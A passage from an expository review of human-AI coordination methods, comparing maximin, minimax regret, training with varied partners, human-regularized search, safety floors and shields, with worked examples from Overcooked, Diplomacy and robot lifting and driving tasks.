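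Sixty online workers then each played all five kitchens with one type of AI. The AI trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play program's habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, that program usually played as if everyone would go round one way, and it kept colliding with people until they gave way. The AI trained with the human model could lead or follow.

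None of these programs planned for the worst case, so the experiment is evidence about the harm that results when a program expects a partner like itself. It doesn't measure how much maximin would lose.

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether training with the human model might help because the model behaves more erratically than a self-play program and so exposes the AI to more situations. That benefit wouldn't require the model to resemble a person. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the programs trained in a population also did badly, but they proposed testing it by training one self-play program on many kitchens.

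Later results supported this explanation more strongly than expected. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play programs for each of the same five kitchens and paired them with each other. They then repeated the training but started practice games from situations that had come up when different programs played together. Each program still practised only with itself.

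| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: another program | Wider practice: own partner | Wider practice: another program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Wider practice removed most of the loss in Forced Coordination and over half of it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the programs failed mainly because they met unfamiliar situations, and less because their conventions clashed. But people create situations that other programs don't. The researchers themselves played alongside the programs that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained with human data. Even in Cramped Room, these programs could get stuck if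 a person left plates on several counters.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the proposed one. They trained a program by self-play on randomly generated kitchens, then tested it with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It outscored a program that had trained in the test kitchen itself with a varied population of partners. The best method designed for a single kitchen scored higher still, but people found the self-play program less frustrating and bumped into it less often. So an AI can learn to work with people without any recordings of them, although the study didn't compare it with an AI trained on human data.

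Training in varied environments doesn't always prevent private conventions. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple task in which two players must meet at the same goal. With new partners and new goal locations, a program trained by self-play in varied environments scored about half as much as one trained with both varied environments and varied partners. The method that varied both also scored highest with 73 human partners in *Overcooked*.

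Having a language model write a player's strategy as computer code may be another way to avoid private conventions. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models for strategies that would work with unknown partners. In one kitchen from Gessler and colleagues' harder benchmark, ordinary self-play scored 172 with its own partner and 36 with a partner from another training run. The strategies GPT-6 Astra wrote scored 198 and 191. The model could test its drafts only against themselves, so self-play feedback doesn't have to produce private conventions. However, all the partners in this comparison were programs, and a language model has already learned a good deal about people from text.

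### What a partner's actions reveal

A worst-case planner also ignores what people's actions show about their goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a situation, now called an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot can learn what the person wants by observing what they do.

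In one example, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. A maximin robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 for any θ.

Suppose the person makes two of whichever item they prefer. If they make two staples, the robot can infer that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average. The same holds for paperclips. The maximin robot ignores what the person made, so it scores 17.5 points less on average.

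A person who understands this can do even better by choosing actions that teach the robot their preferences. If θ is 0.49, making two staples is worth 1.02 and making one of each item is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while one of each can signal that the person has almost no preference, so the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own choice and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

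These signals are trustworthy because the person and the robot share payoffs. An attacker may act to mislead a system that learns from behaviour, but a partner who did so would lower their own payoff too. The robot also has to expect a sensible amount of human error. In simulations of a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that treated people's behaviour as random learned nothing from it. A robot that assumed perfect behaviour learned less than one that allowed for some mistakes, because many different preferences could lead to the same perfect behaviour.

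An AI that expects too much of its partner can also ignore information. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an *Overcooked* player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. A program trained with partners who all try to maximize the score doesn't account for this preference and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

### When intentions are unknown or mixed

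A defender of maximin can reply that the AI has no guarantee that the human will cooperate. Some people don't cooperate even in experiments on cooperation. An appendix to *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* reports that 41 games, out of at most 300, were removed because people made little effort to cook and mostly watched the AI or got in its way. The researchers suspect that these players wanted to see where the AI would break. With those games included, the advantage over self-play just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

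Bad intentions also make signals less useful. Suppose the person in the paperclip example shows their true preference with probability h and otherwise shows the opposite. A robot that trusts the signal earns 67.5 when the person is honest and 22.5 when they aren't, so trusting the signal beats making 50 of each only if h is above 0.61.

People who disagree with each other can mislead a robot without wishing it any harm. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) notes that an impossibility theorem applies to assistance games with several people. One difficulty is that a person can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the robot serves two people with θ values of 0.4 and 0.9, and it acts on the average of what they report. If both are honest, the average is 0.65 and the robot makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 36 to the first person. If that person instead claims that paperclips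 are worthless (θ = 0), the average falls to 0.45 and the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to the first person.

The effect of a few uncooperative people depends mostly on how much damage they can do. If one person in seven refuses to help (roughly the share of obstructive games in the *Overcooked* study), lifting the table earns 8.6 on average and working alone earns 2. If a failed lift injures someone and is worth −40, lifting earns only 2.9 on average, and one more refusal in every fifty attempts would make working alone better.

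## What can replace the worst case when the human may be a partner?

A designer who thinks a person will probably help, but can't be sure, has alternatives to both maximin and blind trust. Some change what the AI tries to minimise, some use evidence about how people behave, and some reserve worst-case planning for accidents.

### Minimising regret in the lifting example

A robot can use minimax regret when it doesn't know whether the person will help. Suppose it lifts the table with probability p and otherwise works alone. If the person helps, the robot earns 2 + 8p when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 8(1 − p). If the person doesn't help, it earns 2(1 − p) when it could have earned 2, so its regret is 2p. The larger of the two regrets is smallest at p = 0.8, where both are 1.6. A maximin robot always works alone, so its regret is 8 if the person helps.

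The limit of 1.6 also covers people who help only some of the time, but using it lowers the guaranteed payoff. Against someone who never helps, the robot earns 0.4 on average instead of 2.

If a failed lift injures someone and has a payoff of −40, the second regret becomes 42p and the best p falls to 0.16. The robot still attempts about one lift in six, and its average payoff with a person who always lets go is −4.72. Few designers would accept that, even though it correctly solves the problem as stated, because an injury is measured on the same scale as a missed chance to carry a table and differs only in size.

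Minimax regret also doesn't help the robot match its partner's convention. In the narrow kitchen, the partner might always walk clockwise or always anticlockwise. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin to choose a direction, as a maximin robot would.

### Regret as a training aim

Villin and colleagues trained one program to minimise its largest regret in the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma and compared it with programs trained for other objectives. They trained all the programs with the same nine partners.

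| Training aim | Average payoff | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Best average with the practice partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

The regret-trained program lost 0.74 of its guaranteed payoff but cut its largest regret by more than half. With 512 new partners who resembled the old ones, its largest regret was 4.35, still the lowest of the three, although maximin now had the best average.

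Villin and colleagues also proved that if each new partner is within a distance ε of some practice partner, the largest regret grows by less than εT² times the largest payoff in a round, where T is the number of rounds. Here that limit is 0.5 × 9 × 5 = 22.5, which is more than the 15 points anyone can earn in the whole game. The theorem is therefore much less reassuring than the test, in which the largest regret grew by 0.56.

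The results were weaker in the cooking game, where the regret-trained program averaged 172 with new partners, compared with 196 for the maximin program. To calculate regret, the trainer needs the best possible score with each partner. Villin and colleagues could only estimate these scores by training more programs, and they suspect the estimates were too rough.

Regret does solve one problem with maximin training. A partner who ruins every plan causes no regret, because nobody could have done better, so the AI doesn't waste practice on such partners. A partner who ruins only some plans is harder to exclude. *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training an AI and training new partners with whom it does badly. Without further constraints, the second step produces partners who cooperate with one particular teammate and refuse to work with anyone else, which creates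 a lot of regret but teaches the AI very little.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen robot that stops for the rest of the session if anyone comes too close. A teammate who keeps clear can do well with it, but if it stops in a narrow corridor, nobody can finish a dish. They therefore also reward each new partner for how well its best possible teammate could do from every situation that comes up in training. In a simpler version that considers only the start of the game, giving this reward a weight of 4 ensures that the best teammate can get at least 80 per cent of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest.

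They tested the idea in a five-round game where one action ends the game and takes a point from each player. Without the extra reward, the trained partners were almost certain to choose this action in over a third of the 341 possible situations. With the reward, they almost never chose it.

The AI trained in this way was tested with unfamiliar partners, all of them programs, in a foraging game and the five original *Overcooked* kitchens. It had the highest average score in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where each player can make soup alone. The best program there had practised with partners that tried to minimise its score. That program was the worst in the foraging game and in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score much alone. So worst-case training did well when the AI could manage without its partner, but badly when it needed the partner's help, as in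 the lifting example.

### Practising with many partners

Fictitious co-play is a simpler way to prepare for unknown partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced it in 2021 in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They trained a set of programs by self-play from different random starting points and kept copies from early, middle and late in training. Earlier copies play worse than later ones, and programs from different starting points play differently. A new program then learned to play with all of these copies.

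Training with varied practice partners can help with conventions in a way that minimax regret can't. If half the partners walk clockwise, a program with a memory can learn to watch which way its partner goes and follow. It may collide with its partner on the first lap but not on the next twenty. In *Overcooked*, Strouse and colleagues found that their program scored higher with people than programs trained by self-play or with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

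Several later methods vary the practice partners in other ways, and researchers have tested some of these methods with people. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) varied the weights on extra rewards that shape a program's behaviour during training. People scored significantly more with its program than with a self-play program in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained a program with a range of deliberately imperfect partners and tested it with 40 people. It reports that the training also worked with people, though the program generally scored lower with them than with other programs, partly because some participants had little experience of the game.

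Much of the gain may come from the wider range of situations that varied partners create. Gessler and colleagues traced most failures in the original *Overcooked* to unfamiliar situations, and they consider the game an unsuitable test of coordination with strangers.

None of these methods gives a guaranteed minimum. In the lifting example, a program whose practice partners usually helped would lift every time and earn nothing with a saboteur, or −40 if the table fell on someone. Adding a few saboteurs to the practice set would make the program more careful, but only about the kinds of sabotage those saboteurs use.

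### Staying close to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the armies of European powers. They need each other's support to make progress, but only one can win outright, so every alliance may end in betrayal. Maximin is nearly useless here because the other six players could destroy anyone by attacking together. Self-play also has problems. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program without human data for a version without negotiation, and it learned a way of playing that didn't fit with programs trained on human games.

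The solution was to let the program look for better moves but charge it for departing from what people do. Jacob, Wu and colleagues set out this method in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a in the current position, and Q(a) the action's expected payoff. The program chooses a with probability proportional to

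τ(a) exp(Q(a)/κ)

where κ sets the charge. A very large κ makes the program imitate people, and a very small one makes it maximise its payoff. If τ is the same for every action, this is the logit formula with λ = 1/κ. The program uses the same formula to predict the other players, so it expects them to be roughly human and also to notice good moves.

Suppose people in the kitchen walk clockwise 80 per cent of the time. Two programs that only maximise their payoff may settle on either direction. If both use the formula with κ = 0.5, the only stable outcome is that they walk clockwise 96 per cent of the time. With κ = 0.1, the pull towards human behaviour is too weak to prevent both walking anticlockwise from being stable. A designer therefore has to choose κ as well as collect the data.

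Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues developed the method further in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They entered two programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both programs averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games. In the same year, Meta's program Cicero combined a related method with a language model to play the full game with negotiation. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

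This is the best evidence in this section from a game with mixed interests, because the human players were free to betray the programs and had good reason to. But they were trying to win. The formula gives very little probability to a player throwing away a good position just to ruin the program, because such moves are rare in human games and have a low payoff. The method also needs a large record of human play, which doesn't exist for a new kind of AI system.

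### A prediction with a safety floor

A designer who has a prediction but doesn't fully trust it can limit how much the AI may lose by relying on it. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, call their method Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS). The leader assumes that the follower will behave as predicted with probability w and will otherwise play a best response to the leader's commitment x. It maximises

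w L(x, prediction) + (1 − w) L(x, best response)

subject to L(x, j) ≥ V − r for every follower action j.

V is the maximin value, so r is the most the leader is willing to lose compared with maximin. The leader can compute its commitment in the same way as an SSE, with these changes to the linear programs.

In the small two-by-two game, suppose the leader predicts that the follower will choose c. Row a earns 2 whether the prediction is right or the follower plays a best response. The SSE commitment earns 1.67 if the prediction is right and 3.67 against a best response, which averages 3.67 − 2w when the prediction has weight w. The leader therefore switches from the SSE commitment to row a when w reaches 0.83. By switching, it gains 0.33 if the prediction is right and loses 1.67 if the follower plays a best response. The ratio of gain to loss is one fifth, which equals (1 − w)/w. Damer and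 Gini proved that this equality holds at every such switch, so w sets the exact odds at which the leader is willing to bet on its prediction.

The SSE commitment can earn a third of a point less than maximin, so the leader can use it only if the other parameter, r, is at least 1/3. If r is smaller, the leader plays row a regardless of w.

In the lifting example, the robot can lift with probability at most r/2, so each point it risks gains four points with a helpful person. Setting r = 1.6 allows the same mix as minimax regret. If a failed lift is worth −40, each point risked gains only 0.19 points. A designer can use these two figures to judge whether the risk is worth taking, without estimating how likely people are to help.

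A low w protects the robot less than it seems to. When the payoffs are shared, the human's best response is to help, so a robot that relies little on its prediction plans as if its partner were ideal. Only r protects it against sabotage, and even r doesn't help if the human has an action that hurts the robot equally whatever the robot does. V is then already as low as that action can make it, so the robot can follow its prediction even with r = 0.

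Damer and Gini also let the program adjust both parameters over 100 rounds. It raises w when the prediction fits the follower's past moves better than a noisy best response does. It raises r by whatever it has earned above V, plus a small allowance, so it mostly risks its winnings. They tested it against other programs in a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which some outcomes suit both players. It took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise an opponent that played best responses, and it soon went back to maximin against one designed only to hurt it. But when an opponent spent 50 rounds gathering information before exploiting it, the program had built up a large r and was slow to react. Damer and Gini give no guarantee for the way it learns w.

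Another weakness they acknowledge is that a mildly hostile opponent can hold the program down to its maximin value, when the program might have done better by offering that opponent more to cooperate.

### Working out who the partner is

An AI that meets the same person repeatedly can revise its assumptions about them. Suppose half of all people help nine times in ten and the other half help one time in ten. Lifting earns 5 on average at first, so the robot tries it. If the person doesn't help, the probability that they are the helpful kind drops to 10 per cent, and another lift would earn only 1.8 on average.

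The robot should try again if at least one more attempt is to follow. Another attempt earns 0.2 less on average than working alone, but it has an 18 per cent chance of success, which would bring the odds back to even and make the following lift worth 5 instead of 2. That chance adds an average of 0.54 to the following lift alone, more than the 0.2 lost. A robot that considered only the current lift would now work alone for ever, and it would never find out if it had been unlucky with a helpful person.

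In *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020) study an assistant that, once released, can see what its user does but not how satisfied the user is. They prove that an assistant with one fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than one that knows the user's type. In one of their methods, the assistant prepares a good policy for each of many types, estimates the user's type from their actions, and uses the policy for the nearest type. They also bound the loss from a wrong estimate, but the bound can be very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, and the user strongly affects what happens next, the bound can exceed the largest possible total reward even when the estimate is off by only 0.01.

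The assistant needs to know how each type behaves, and that may depend on what the assistant does. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) deals with this for a robot and a person who must repair two machines together. The robot doesn't know which machine the person wants to repair first. The method works out what a person with each preference would do if that person also controlled the robot. It then removes that control and adds some randomness, which gives the robot a rough model of each type of person without recordings of people.

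Advice raises a similar problem, because a user may ignore it. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give an example with two choices in a row. Going left at the start earns 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, which earns 1 if the user gets it right and −1 if not. A user without help goes left. An assistant that recommends the best route, right and then right again, gives a user who follows each piece of advice with probability α an average of

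(1 − α)/2 + α²

because a user who ignores the second piece of advice picks at random. This is more than 0.5 only if α is above one-half. At α = 0.25 it is 0.44, so correct advice leaves the user worse off than none. Dieckow and Murena's assistant estimates α as it goes along. In a simulated navigation task with users who rarely took advice, it did as well as an assistant that knew α from the start. The assistant's performance suffered most when it greatly overestimated how often users would listen.

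People also change as they play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) describes an *Overcooked* program that keeps updating its estimate of its partner's strategy. When the researchers made the program assume a fixed strategy instead, scores fell noticeably in the second half of each game. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people each played 32 rounds with several programs. Half of them preferred the program that learned from its earlier rounds with them, and many noticed that it was improving.

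A patient adversary can mislead all these methods, just as a follower can mislead a leader who is learning the follower's payoffs. If someone helps the robot lift four times and then lets go on the fifth, which earns −40, the five attempts earn a total of 0. Working alone would have earned 10.

### Planning for the worst only where it matters

A different approach is to assume the worst about only some events, so that the robot can be optimistic about the rest. In the lifting example with a possible injury, the robot could plan for the person letting go at any moment by carrying the table just above the floor. Suppose this is slower and lowers the value of a successful lift from 10 to 9, but a dropped table now hurts nobody and has a value of 0. Lifting is then better than working alone if the person helps more than 22 per cent of the time, instead of 84 per cent.

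In *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Fernandez and colleagues apply this idea to a robot crossing the paths of pedestrians. A maximin robot always assumes that people may try to get in its way, so it slows down early or takes long detours. Their robot instead uses an ordinary prediction of where people will walk. It plans for the worst case only at critical states, where a sudden change in someone's speed could cause a collision, and rejects any movement that leads to such a collision.

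They simulated 20 crossings with three pedestrians.

| Planner | Average delay | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin throughout | 4.95 seconds | 0 |
| Ordinary prediction, with a last-moment safety check | 3.35 seconds | 0 |
| Worst case at critical states only | 3.22 seconds | 0 |

The new planner cut the delay by 35 per cent compared with maximin. It was about as fast as the planner with a last-moment check but had to slow down unexpectedly 55 per cent less often. A planner without any safety check would have collided in 70 per cent of the trials.

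The zero collision counts need careful interpretation because Lo and colleagues counted a collision only if the robot came within 0.8 metres of someone while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second, and the robot's safety manoeuvre was to slow to that speed. They based the simulated pedestrians on people they had watched around a robot in a public atrium. Some simulated pedestrians were pushy, but none was trying to cause a collision, and the researchers explicitly exclude adversaries.

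Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, limit the worst case by assuming a little about the person. They argue that this is necessary because a robot can't drive both safely and usefully near someone who wants to crash into it. They assume that the person may do anything until an accident threatens, and will then take some basic evasive action, such as braking at a certain minimum rate while steering in any direction. They also assume that the person is prepared for the robot to do something equally basic, such as braking without changing direction.

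A shield then checks each action that the robot's normal program proposes. It allows the action if the robot could still avoid an accident afterwards by braking, assuming the person does their part. Otherwise, the robot brakes. The shield checks every response this assumption allows, so it doesn't need to predict which one the person will choose.

Suppose a robot car wants to pull in ahead of a human driver when both are travelling at 10 metres per second. The robot can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 12.5 metres to stop. If the driver reacts within a second and brakes at least as hard, they need at most 22.5 metres, so a gap of 10 metres is enough. If the shield assumes only half that braking rate, the gap must grow to 22.5 metres. If the driver might never brake, no gap is large enough, because the robot may have to stop at some point. The robot therefore has to wait more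 often when the shield assumes less about the driver.

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in a driving simulation with simulated drivers and with people using a keyboard. The robot avoided accidents even when its normal program ignored the other car. The designer still has to choose sensible emergency actions. On a motorway, for example, the robot should pull over before stopping.

### What each method loses to an adversary

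| Method | What the designer needs to know | What it still guarantees | What an adversary can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | The payoffs and the possible responses | A limit on regret | Hold the robot to 0.4 in the lifting example, or −4.72 if a failed lift causes injury |
| Practice with many partners | How to produce varied partners | Nothing | Use any behaviour missing from practice |
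| Staying close to human play | How people usually act, from many examples | Nothing | Act in ways that are rare among people |
| RSRS | The payoffs, a prediction and an acceptable loss | At least V − r | Take r, and increase r first by behaving well |
| Inferring the partner's type | The possible types and how each behaves | A limit on the loss from a small error | Imitate a helpful type until the stakes are high |
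| Worst case at critical states | How suddenly people can move | No collision within those limits | Move outside the limits, or keep blocking the robot |
| Shield | An evasive action that people will take | No accident if they take it | Refuse to take it |

Designers can combine these methods. A shield works with any underlying program, so it could protect people from a robot that had learned teamwork from varied partners and had no guarantee of its own. An adversary who is unwilling to get hurt could then do little more than delay the robot, but that may not be hard. In Lo and colleagues' study, which had no hostile pedestrians, the robot had to slow down in 74 per cent of its encounters with a single pushy pedestrian, compared with 21 per cent with a cooperative one.
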